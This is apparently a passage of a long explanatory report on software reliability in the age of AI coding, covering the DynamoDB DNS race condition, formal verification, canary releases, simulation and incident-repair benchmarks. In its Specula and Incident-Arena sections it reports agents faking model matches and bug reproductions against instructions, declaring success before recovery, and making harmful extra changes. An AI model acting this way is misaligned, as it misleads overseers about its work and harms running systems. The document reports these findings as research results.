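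Few sources count actual outages. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare since 2020. Nineteen happened in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year from 2020 to 2025. However, the tracker may have recorded recent outages more thoroughly, and the count doesn't show how many involved AI. Woodruff argues that companies ship AI-written code faster than anyone can review it, but concedes that nobody can attribute any of the November outages to such code.

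To find out, a company would have to record whether a person or AI wrote each change, trace every incident to the change that caused it, and compare similar kinds of work. The first step is difficult in most codebases because people and AI edit the same lines and often leave no record of who wrote what, as *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out. Google has solved this problem and published revert rates by author, but it has not published data on outages, which users would notice.

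## Can formal specifications and proofs catch system-wide effects?

Revert rates and outage counts measure harm that has already happened. Formal methods aim to find faults earlier by using mathematics to cover every behaviour of a design or program, whereas a test covers only one. In model checking, an engineer writes a simplified description of a system, called a model, and a computer checks every state the model can reach. In a formal proof, logical steps lead to a conclusion about the design or code, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

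With either method, somebody first has to state what should be true. Often this is an invariant, a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. For the web shop, one invariant would be "No order has two successful charges." *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) explains that the model checker for TLA+, a widely used modelling language, examines every reachable state of a finite version of the system, say one with three servers and two requests. A proof can cover any number of servers and requests.

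### How an old plan replaced a new one

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with the kind of fault that model checking is well suited to finding. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the fault. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS constantly adds and removes machines, so automated processes keep the DNS entries current. A Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors apply the plans, running independently in case one fails.

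Before an Enactor begins, it checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates one address after another and deletes plans that are much older than its own. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed the check but then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere and started its clean-up. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for Northern Virginia and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every machine address from the entry. No Enactor could repair the system after that, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

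Engineers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process acts first. A small model is enough to reproduce it. It has one address and two Enactors, A and B, and it records which plan is in use, which plans exist, and what each Enactor is doing. Four actions are possible:

- **Plan:** the Planner creates a plan with the next number.
- **Check:** an idle Enactor takes the newest plan and continues if its number is higher than that of the plan in use.
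- **Apply:** an Enactor that has checked its plan puts it into use.
- **Clean up:** an Enactor that has just applied a plan deletes all plans at least two numbers older. (The real threshold isn't public.)

The invariant is that the plan in use exists. At the start, plan 1 is in use.

| Step | Action | Plan in use | Plans that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner creates plan 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | A checks plan 2, which is newer than 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
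| 3 | Planner creates plan 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | Planner creates plan 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | B checks plan 4, which is newer than 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | B applies plan 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 7 | A applies plan 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 8 | B cleans up and deletes plans 1 and 2 | 2 | 3, 4 |

After step 8 the plan in use no longer exists. A model checker finds this by trying every action possible at the start, then every action possible after each of those, and so on. It tries all shorter sequences before any with eight steps, and none of them breaks this invariant.

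Ordinary tests would probably miss the fault. Three Enactors with three actions each and a Planner that creates three plans can interleave in up to 12!/(3!)⁴ = 369,600 orders. In tests, an Enactor usually finishes within moments of its check, so the same few harmless orders keep recurring. A model checker explores possible orders regardless of how likely they are.

### What somebody has to think of

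The checker finds the sequence only if the model allows it. An engineer might reasonably combine Check and Apply into one action, since little time normally passes between them. In that model, A can't apply plan 2 once plan 4 is in use, and the checker searches every state without finding an error. The model doesn't need to include a clock or specify how long the delay lasts, but it has to let other processes act between the check and the update.

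The choice of invariant matters just as much. AWS makes each update in a single transaction so that an address always receives one consistent plan. An engineer could therefore choose the invariant that no address ever has a mixture of two plans. This invariant holds in all eight steps, so a checker that tests only this property correctly reports success.

An engineer can easily notice that an invariant is too weak by removing a safeguard from the model and checking whether the invariant still holds. For example, the rule against mixtures still holds without the check for newer plans. The check must therefore serve some other purpose, and identifying it helps the engineer find the missing invariant. A coding agent could remove each safeguard in turn and list the ones whose removal violates no invariant.

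*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe and colleagues, 2015) describes how AWS engineers had used TLA+ since 2011, including on DynamoDB. In DynamoDB's design, the model checker found a bug that could lose data. The bug took at least 35 steps to trigger and had got past design reviews, code reviews and tests. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) also describes P, a newer modelling language, and a tool that compares logs of the running software with the specification. Amazon doesn't mention in its account of the outage whether anyone had modelled the DNS automation. Even a thorough check of a database's design doesn't prevent an outage caused by the program that publishes the database's address.

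Engineers cannot check every part of a system together. If ten services can each be in 1,000 states, the combined system can be in up to 10³⁰, and checking them all at a billion states a second would take about 30 trillion years. Engineers therefore have to draw a boundary and rely on domain assumptions about everything outside it, but many system-wide effects cross such boundaries.

### From a few plans to any number

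One repair would be for the DNS service to accept a plan only if it is newer than the one in use at the moment of the update. A model checker could confirm this for two Enactors and four plans. A short proof covers any number of both:

1. The number of the plan in use never falls, because every update raises it.
2. Once an Enactor has applied plan *p*, the plan in use is therefore *p* or newer.
3. The clean-up deletes only plans numbered *p* − 2 or lower, so it never deletes the plan in use.
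4. Every deleted plan is older than the plan in use, so no Enactor can apply one.

This proof covers the design, but the program may still differ from it. For example, a programmer might compare plan numbers as text, which puts "10" before "9". Proofs about the code itself rule out such mistakes. Some teams now prove properties of the machine instructions directly, so they don't have to trust the compiler that translates source code into those instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete program on the type of processor found in most servers.

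### What AI has made cheaper

Proofs about real code used to take experts years. AI models are well suited to writing them because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof, however convincing it looks, and the agent has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort so far, a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs and check for crashes. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, not just those a fuzz test tries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of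 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, and Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs during the project.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The guarantee covers 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. It assumes a single-threaded program (one that does one thing at a time) running on a modelled processor and operating system. Under those assumptions, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. In most cases the proofs don't show that a library returns the right answer. Proofs of this kind also could not have revealed the DynamoDB fault, which involved two processes and could occur without either one crashing.

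In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proved more ambitious properties of the code that encrypts messages for Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. A computer checks the proof, but people have to judge whether the specifications and definitions describe the right properties and the right machine.

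For distributed systems, progress on formal models matters more. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had four language models write TLA+ models of real software. They then recorded what the software did and tested whether each TLA+ model allowed the same steps. All four language models did well on a spinlock, a simple lock with 213 lines of code. On Etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent across servers, only Claude Sonnet 4 got as far as this comparison, and its TLA+ model matched 7.69% of the code's actions. A tool that translated the code statement by statement raised that to 15.38%.

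A year later, much of that difficulty had gone. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents read the code, propose invariants, write a formal model of it, compare the model with recordings of the real program and run the model checker. When the checker finds a violation, an agent tries to reproduce the failure in the real program and saves it as a test. With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula scored 100% on every SysMoBench measure for five other systems, including MongoDB, though the researchers wrote the invariants for that comparison by hand.

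Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 systems. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 that the researchers reported. A check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57, whereas people had taken months to write the group's earlier models. The shortest sequences leading to a failure had a median of nine steps, about as many as in the DynamoDB example.

One of these checks began when developers of libgomp, a library for parallel programs, asked for help with a proposed patch to speed up a barrier, the point where threads wait for each other. Specula found that the patch could lose a cancellation signal, so that some threads would stop while others carried on. It also found a deadlock (where threads wait forever) that had been in the existing code for at least five years. The check took six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

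The number of bugs found depended on both the model and the procedure. On the five systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8, 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.8 found 2 without Specula's procedure.

### Bugs in verified systems

The main objection to formal verification is that verified systems have failed anyway. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were at the boundary between the verified code and what it relied on, such as the unverified code connecting it to the network and the disk. The proofs were valid, but some of their assumptions about the verified code's environment were false.

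AI-written proofs have not removed this weakness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a more recent case. The proved code had no memory errors in 105 million test runs. The two bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and at least one was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, where proving the design could not reveal errors in an implementation that had diverged from it.

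Fonseca and colleagues also found no errors in the protocols that the three teams had verified, although protocol errors are common in ordinary distributed systems. The proofs had therefore worked, and the remaining bugs were in places that a reviewer could have listed in advance. So it still makes sense to use proofs, and to publish their assumptions with them.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns of a newer danger, the sheer number of proofs. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and other experts studied the result. AI has made it easy to prove trivial properties and call the software verified. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved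 from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company, but another firm's experience supports them. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into dozens of rounds of reviewing definitions and statements.

Some of this checking can be automatic. Specula and AWS both compare a model with recordings of the real program, which exposes many differences. But if the slow Enactor had never been delayed before, no recording would have shown an old plan replacing a new one. The model would have had to include that possibility because the code allows it.

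Agents can also cheat in these comparisons. An agent modeling the storage system Kudu made its model match a recording by letting a server overwrite its log unconditionally. The altered model could then lose data that the real program would have kept. Specula caught this by checking the model against the known rules of Raft. Agents using the weaker Sonnet 4.6 also faked six bug reproductions by inserting an impossible state into the running program, which their instructions prohibited.

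### Can AI supply the missing invariant?

Specula's agents propose invariants and must cite evidence for each. They drew on code and comments for 87% of the invariants, on issue reports and similar discussions for 74%, and on documentation for only 20% (many invariants have several sources). Nearly four in five concern details of the particular program rather than the general protocol it follows. So agents can find many rules that the developers never stated as rules.

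One example closely resembles the DynamoDB fault. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, a component notifies others when it sets up a backup group. The agent inferred that the component must also notify them when it removes the group. The component didn't, so the others kept relying on a group that no longer existed. An agent with access to Amazon's code might well have proposed that the plan in use must exist, since "never delete something that is in use" is a common rule in software, but nobody outside Amazon can test this.

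The invariants that agents propose are often wrong at first, and agents had to revise them for 36 of the 48 systems. For a link with two gateways, an agent proposed that the two should never both be on standby, but that can legitimately happen while one takes over from the other. The rule was valid only after four corrections.

Another risk of inferring rules from existing code is that the code may be wrong. MongoDB can be set to report data as saved once most servers hold it in memory, before it reaches a disk. The agent recognised from the project's history that the developers had chosen this for speed, and it weakened the invariant to allow it. But if the developers had weakened the guarantee by accident and described it in the same way, the agent could easily have treated the mistake as intended. Only somebody who knows the requirement can tell a deliberate choice from a mistake. Cheng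 and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may not capture every property a system should have.

An elaborate procedure may not always be necessary. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports on four ways of using language models to find violations of a program's implicit rules, and the simplest methods worked best. The results differ from Specula's, perhaps because a careful reader can spot many logic bugs in the code, while few readers can work through 369,600 orders of events.

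### Why overload usually escapes proof

The DNS fault lasted less than three hours, but the outage went on for more than 14. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., another part of AWS failed in a way that no invariant about plans would have covered. The program that manages the physical servers for EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, holds a lease on each server and has to renew it every few minutes. It couldn't renew them without DynamoDB, so leases had expired across the region. It tried to restore them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

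Proofs and model checks mostly concern safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For EC2, one such property would be that AWS never starts a customer's machine on a server without a lease. As far as Amazon's account shows, this property held all night, which is why customers who wanted a new machine got an error message.

The system failed to ensure that every server eventually gets a lease. This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Engineers can express this in a model, but most models have no clock, so an attempt to get a lease may time out at any moment. The checker would then report a failure even for a single server on an idle system. To exclude such cases, engineers add a fairness assumption, for example that an attempt succeeds if the program repeats it often enough. That assumption is reasonable under normal load,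 but it was false during the overload, so it would have excluded this failure from the model.

Whether the leases recover depends on the numbers involved. Suppose 60,000 servers need a lease at once, the program can set up 100 a second, and an attempt expires after five minutes. The full queue would take ten minutes, so half of the attempts expire before the program reaches them. With 20,000 servers, the program finishes in 200 seconds, before any attempt expires. Some model checkers can handle time and probability, but someone has to supply the program's speed, which in a real overload falls as the queue grows. Newcombe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict this kind of slowdown.

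AI has done little to change this so far. The models in SysMoBench violated 41.9% of the liveness properties, compared with 8.3% of the safety properties, and 99.1% of the invariants that Specula proposed were safety properties. Some failures to respond, however, have a logical cause that a checker can find. Specula found one in HashiCorp's version of Raft that doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. A leading server whose disk has stalled keeps sending messages that show it is running, which stops the other servers from replacing it.

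Amazon's plans after the outage follow the same division. AWS promised to fix the race condition in the DNS automation before switching the automation back on. It is also building additional tests of the lease manager's recovery at scale.

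## Can simulation, staged release and rollback make up for missing foresight?

AWS can run a recovery test without predicting how its lease manager will behave, because it only has to watch what happens. Staged release applies the same idea to production. Engineers don't have to foresee every effect of a change if they can notice harm early and undo it. Suppose a change makes every checkout fail, and the web shop, which handles 600 purchases a second, takes 15 minutes to notice and reverse it. A release to all customers loses 540,000 purchases, while a release to 1% of them loses 5,400.

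### From 1% of customers to all of them

In a canary release, a team gives a change to a small share of machines or users first and watches before going further. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to install the change on part of the service, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a release process that acts on the verdict. For the shop, the steps might be:

1. The team installs the new checkout version on servers that handle 1% of purchases.
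2. A program compares these servers with others that run the old version at the same time. (Yesterday's figures would be a poor comparison, because traffic changes from day to day.)
3. If the new version produces clearly more errors or slower answers, the program performs a rollback, which means it returns those servers to the old version.
4. Otherwise the share rises to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with another comparison at each stage.

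A feature flag, a switch inside the program, makes the reversal faster. The team can install the new retry code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for 1% of customers. Turning it off again takes seconds, and nobody has to reinstall anything.

Canaries and flags limit the blast radius, meaning how much of a system, or how many users, one faulty change can harm. Other limits are permanent. For example, the shop could divide its customers among ten separate groups of servers, or stop any program that issues more than 100 refunds an hour.

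According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Other safeguards have to deal with the rest. CloudKitchens uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, recommends them as protection against bad AI-written code, although the company hadn't yet seen code quality fall.

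### How many requests does a canary need?

If a fault affects a share *p* of requests at random, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* canary requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects a fraction *p* of requests, a canary must handle about 3/*p* requests. Detecting a fault that hits one request in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 requests. A canary with 1% of the shop's purchases gets 6 a second, so it needs 83 minutes. With 10% of purchases it needs a little over 8 minutes, but a change that breaks every checkout would block ten times as many purchases each minute. The monitoring company New Relic passes on a Google engineer's advice to balance a canary's duration, size and choice of measurements.

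A fault can occur without anyone noticing it. If one purchase in 1,000 already fails, 30,000 purchases normally include about 30 failures. The fault adds three, but the count often varies by five or more by chance. To limit the chances of a missed fault and a false alarm to 5% each, the canary would need about 1.1 million purchases, or roughly two days at 6 a second. Sorting failures by error message can shorten this considerably, because a message that the old version never produced is immediately noticeable. But each extra measurement adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, 64% of harmless releases would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

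Faults that occur only at peak load may never appear in a small canary, however long it runs. If a lock jams only above 90% of a server's capacity, it won't jam during a billion requests at 60%. Engineers can test for this by directing extra traffic to the canary servers, but that doesn't reproduce the effect on services that all the servers share. If the new version sends three times as many calls to the payment provider, a 1% canary raises the provider's load by only 2%, while the full release triples it.

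Shared services were also the weak point in an incident described in Microsoft's *Azure status history*. On 29 September 2026, engineers began to install a new version of an internal service in Sweden at a busy hour. The installation emptied the service's caches, and within 25 minutes a service behind it was receiving about 20 times its normal traffic. An automatic safeguard restarted servers that couldn't reach their database, leaving fewer to handle the load. Engineers reviewed recent releases at 11:21 but didn't connect the traffic to this release until 16:30, half an hour after the service had recovered.

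### Release systems have defects too

Microsoft normally releases changes to its identity service to five groups of machines over several days. In one outage, a latent defect in the release system sent a change to all five groups at once. The defect had also corrupted the data that automatic rollback relied on, so engineers had to reverse the change by hand, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. In a later outage, in October 2025, another software defect let a faulty configuration bypass Azure's safety checks. That outage lasted more than eight hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

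Flags also bring risks, since old ones tend to stay in the code. The trading firm Knight Capital reused a flag that had been out of use for years, but one server didn't receive the new program. According to FlagShark, a vendor's blog, the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes.

Staged release can still help despite these failures, but a team can't assume that its safeguards fail independently. If they did, tests that miss 10% of faults, canaries that miss 10% and rollback that fails 10% of the time would together let through one fault in 1,000. A single defect, like the one in Microsoft's release system, can disable two safeguards at once.

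### Practising on a simulated system

Engineers can also create rare conditions before release. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on Amazon's distributed database of that name, describes deterministic simulation testing, which the developers of FoundationDB, another database, pioneered. Engineers make the program deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same run, and then test it on a simulated network that loses, delays and reorders messages. A starting number, called the seed, typically determines every random event, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

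Simulation can make rare coincidences common. If a failure requires three independent events that each occur in one purchase in 1,000, customers will trigger it about once in a billion purchases. A simulator that makes each event happen one time in ten will trigger it about once in 1,000 simulated purchases. Amazon's engineers concentrate on how the program handles errors, because research they cite found that most bugs in complex distributed systems are in error handling. After release, they cause faults in the running system under load to check that it copes as the simulation predicted.

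This second step, fault injection, covers what a simulator leaves out, such as real hardware. In its best-known form, chaos testing, engineers might, for example, shut down servers or cut connections to see what happens. The survey *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026) finds that chaos testing is good at exposing distributed failures, but that engineers mostly choose faults ad hoc and leave many combinations untried. More systematic methods need extra models or recordings and become impractical as the number of combinations grows.

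Automated tests can find defects that have survived years of ordinary use. *Distribution-Aware Distributed Database Testing (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that the tool DistRanger found 31 previously unknown bugs in four distributed databases, 28 of them in how the databases divide work among machines. Half of the bugs it found in one database, Citus, had gone unnoticed for over four years. Developers have confirmed 21 of the 31.

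A coding agent can't practise on a real payment provider because it would charge real cards. A team can build a simulated copy that accepts the same calls, and let the agent make 100,000 purchases while the copy loses replies and goes offline. This would expose the double charge from the retry request only if the copy charges again when it receives a repeated call. If the copy's builder assumed that the provider recognises repeats, the copy contains the same false domain assumption as the code, and every test passes. Comparing the copy's replies with recorded replies from the real provider can expose some of the builder's mistakes.

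### Which changes deserve a closer look?

Thorough tests and long canary releases take time, so companies try to predict which changes are most likely to cause an outage. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested such risk scores on past changes at Meta. Holding back 10% of changes at random would have caught about 10% of severe incidents. Holding back the 10% that a simple statistical model rated riskiest, based on facts such as the programmer's experience and the number of files changed, would have caught 27.9%. The best language model, which also read the code, caught 1.52 times as many, or about 42%, but only after training on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident.

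Even a good risk score mostly flags harmless changes, because few changes cause outages. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two in 1,000 changes at Meta cause an outage, or about 200 in 100,000. If the score catches 40% of those 200 by holding back 10,000 changes, only 80 of the 10,000 would cause an outage, or one in 125. The other 120 harmful changes would be among the 90,000 that go ahead.

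An engineer who has seen 50 harmless warnings in a row may stop reading them, so Liu and colleagues highlight the parts of a change that most influenced the score. The two highest-ranked parts made up about a quarter of the changed lines and included the lines responsible for an outage 53.85% of the time. A reviewer who reads only those parts has less to check but would miss the cause almost half the time.

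### Agents that repair running systems

AI might also shorten the time between the first alarm and the repair. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to repair each of 20 faults in applications under continuous traffic. To pass, an agent had to restore normal service without losing data or changing anything outside the task's limits. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault.

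The best setup, with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 64.3% of runs. Across all agents, the median time to the first correct action was 3.3 minutes. Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 55% of runs, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining or duplicate records from the fault remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent repaired the fault and then made another, harmful change. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8% and more than doubled the cost.

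The results were much worse when faults overlapped. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. Agents earned credit for grouping related alarms, locating the cause and repairing it, in that order. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed-rule program with no AI model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active, and some left users with up to 50% more failed or slow requests than doing nothing would have.

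Those repair rates may understate how well agents would do in practice. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, even if the agent was close to a repair, and agents could act only once every two minutes. The two models tested, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are also not among the strongest. Tian and colleagues note that the best agents repaired 78.5% of failures on *SREGym* (2026), which presents one failure at a time. But companies most need help during large outages, which often involve several faults at once.

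Few of these studies include people. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, a database benchmark called DBA-Bench. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its problems, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. For now, it seems safer to let an agent find the cause and propose a rollback than to let it experiment on the running system.

### What rollback can't undo

Staged release and rollback are less useful against old defects. A canary comparison needs some servers still running the old version, and none were left for comparison because the July update behind the Microsoft 365 outage had spread worldwide months earlier. In a post quoted by Constantin, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote that the company's normal rollback, staged release and feature flags couldn't quickly reverse a change that old. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered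 worldwide outage* (2026) reports that engineers rolled back recent updates, with no effect. Reversing an old change is also harder because later changes may depend on it and engineers first have to find it. Meta's engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. At 20,000 a day, a three-month-old defect could be in any of 1.8 million changes, although only some of them would affect the failing service.

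An older change can sometimes still be rolled back. On 30 September 2026, many Azure network gateways restarted together and overloaded the service that handles requests for their settings, because an earlier change had made each request slower to process. Microsoft took almost three and a half hours to identify that change. The rollback took an hour once it began, and it ended the incident. Better records of which changes affect processing time might have shortened the outage more than a faster rollback would have.

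A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one has already done. If the retry code double-charges every customer in a 1% canary for 15 minutes, 5,400 people have paid too much. At 40 euros each, the shop owes them 216,000 euros, and some may have overdrawn their accounts. The new version may also have saved orders in a format that the old version can't read, in which case the rollback itself causes errors.

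Recovery can destroy data too. During an older Azure outage, Microsoft kept its service for software teams offline instead of moving it to another region because it wouldn't risk losing customer data, according to Brent Ozar's *Thoughts On Microsoft’s Azure Outage Post-Mortem*. When an action can't be safely undone, a team needs protection before it takes place. The team can delay deletions, cap the number of payments, or run the new version on copies of real requests and discard its results. With copied requests, a new checkout system would calculate what to charge and a program would compare the amount with the old version's, but no customer would be charged by the new system.

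**Legal breaches.** The shop's tax error in New York triggers no alarm at any stage. The new version responds as quickly as the old one, logs no errors and charges customers slightly less, so sales might rise. A canary release that checks only speed and errors would pass. Comparing the average tax per order in each state could catch the mistake, but somebody would have to think of including that measurement. Rolling back the change after an audit would correct future orders, but the shop would still owe the uncollected tax.

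Simulation can help find legal breaches that occur only during a failure. Testers could switch off one data centre in a simulated system and check whether any customer records leave the country. Doing the same in production might itself break the law. Meta deals with part of the legal risk by excluding code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting, from automatic approval. Its RADAR system leaves those changes to human reviewers, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. This works only for code that somebody has recognised as legally sensitive, and nobody may have recognised that the shop's general tax function is.

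### Can the safeguards keep pace with agents?

At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and each change contained 105.9% more significant lines of code, so each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code (1.51 × 2.059). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta's RADAR system now reviews up to 25,000 changes a day and limits each automated source to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on that source's record.

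At Meta, a set of instructions for coding agents qualifies for automatic release only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. This rule is sensible for faults that appear quickly, but a defect like Microsoft's would take so long to cause a recorded incident that many more changes made with the same instructions would be released first.

Simulations and risk scores can keep up with the agents' output if a company pays for more computing. Canary releases are harder to expand because they need real customers, and more code doesn't bring the shop more customers. If each change needs 83 minutes with 1% of purchases, the shop can test 17 changes a day one at a time. It can test about 170 by running ten canaries at once, each on a different 1%, but then no customer uses two of the new versions together, so conflicts between them appear only later.

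The shop could also test changes in batches. If 2% of changes are faulty, a batch of five contains at least one faulty change 9.6% of the time. The team then has to find the faulty change or changes while the harmless ones wait. Alternatively, the shop could use risk scores to reserve long canaries for the changes that seem most dangerous. That uses its traffic better, but a score based on past outages may be low for a change that fails in a new way.

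## Does AI reduce the work of understanding a system, or move it to someone else?

When a risk score holds back a dangerous change, somebody has to understand that change well enough to approve or reject it. Agents might take over much of this work, or they might leave people with more of it and less of the knowledge needed to do it.

Much of the effort in changing a large system goes into finding out how it works, and AI could reduce that effort. An engineer at the web shop who wonders why checkout waits before a second payment attempt may search three repositories, trace the line of code to a colleague who left in 2023, and give up. An agent can read all three repositories and their history in minutes, and any newcomer can question it without taking up a colleague's time. Agents also find things that people have missed. Specula, for example, found a deadlock that had gone unnoticed for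 at least five years. The practitioner essay *Why Software Automation Is Hard* is mostly sceptical, but it says future agents may take in a company's chats, knowledge bases and records of earlier agents' reasoning along with its code, which is more than any employee has read.

The opposing view is that programmers used to learn a system by changing it, but now agents make the changes. People still need to know the system to write specifications, review code and repair it, but they no longer pick up that knowledge by writing code. The essay adds that much of this knowledge was never written down. For example, a team may leave a module alone because three people's attempts to change it ended badly. An agent reading the module wouldn't know that history and would see only code that needs tidying.

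### Naur's programmers and Bainbridge's operators

The second view is older than AI coding tools. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle: someone who has a theory can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can

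- explain which part of the world each part of the program deals with,
- justify why each part is the way it is, and
- respond well to a request for change, by recognising how it resembles what the program already does.

Naur's best example is a compiler that group A wrote and group B had to extend to a slightly larger programming language. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity, when it should have used facilities that the documents discussed at length. Group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it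 useless.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". In his view, a new team would do better to throw the program away and start again.

The evidence for this is a couple of anecdotes in which particular documents were not enough. Naur's conclusion that no documents could be enough rests on a philosophical claim that people recognise similarities they cannot reduce to rules, as they do with faces and tunes. But computers now recognise faces and tunes too, and nobody wrote down the rules for them. So Naur's argument applies to a system that follows written rules, but it is much weaker when applied to a trained model.

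Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Operators lose skills they don't use, but they have to take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual. Nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person who has to check those decisions has "an impossible task". Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

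Unlike plant operators, code reviewers don't have to decide within seconds, and they can run the program or ask the agent questions. An engineer on call is more like a plant operator when agents wrote the service and have maintained it for a year without trouble. Bainbridge noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Reviewers also get practice while agents still make many mistakes, so lack of practice should become a bigger problem as agents improve.

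### Could an agent hold the theory?

An agent that starts each session by reading the code and its records is doing what Naur called revival. Naur objected that revival takes a long time and frustrates the people who attempt it, which matters less if an agent can do it in ten minutes. He also objected that the revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the program. That objection still applies to agents, and they add another problem, because they may revive different theories in different sessions and patch the code to fit each one.

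Several benchmarks test whether agents can answer questions about a codebase. *RepoProbe* (2026) includes questions about behaviour and design reasons, and grades the replies against answers that developers had accepted. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) tries to separate reasoning about code from remembering its documentation. *RepoNav* (2026), a tool that helps agents navigate a repository, scored 80.33 on one such benchmark with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 78.97 and 76.12 for two other methods. It helped most with "why" questions whose answers are spread over several files.

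Agents don't always find the right files, though. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), they had to find files such as the tests for a piece of code or the code behind an error report. On 27–35% of 287 samples, they opened none of the files they needed.

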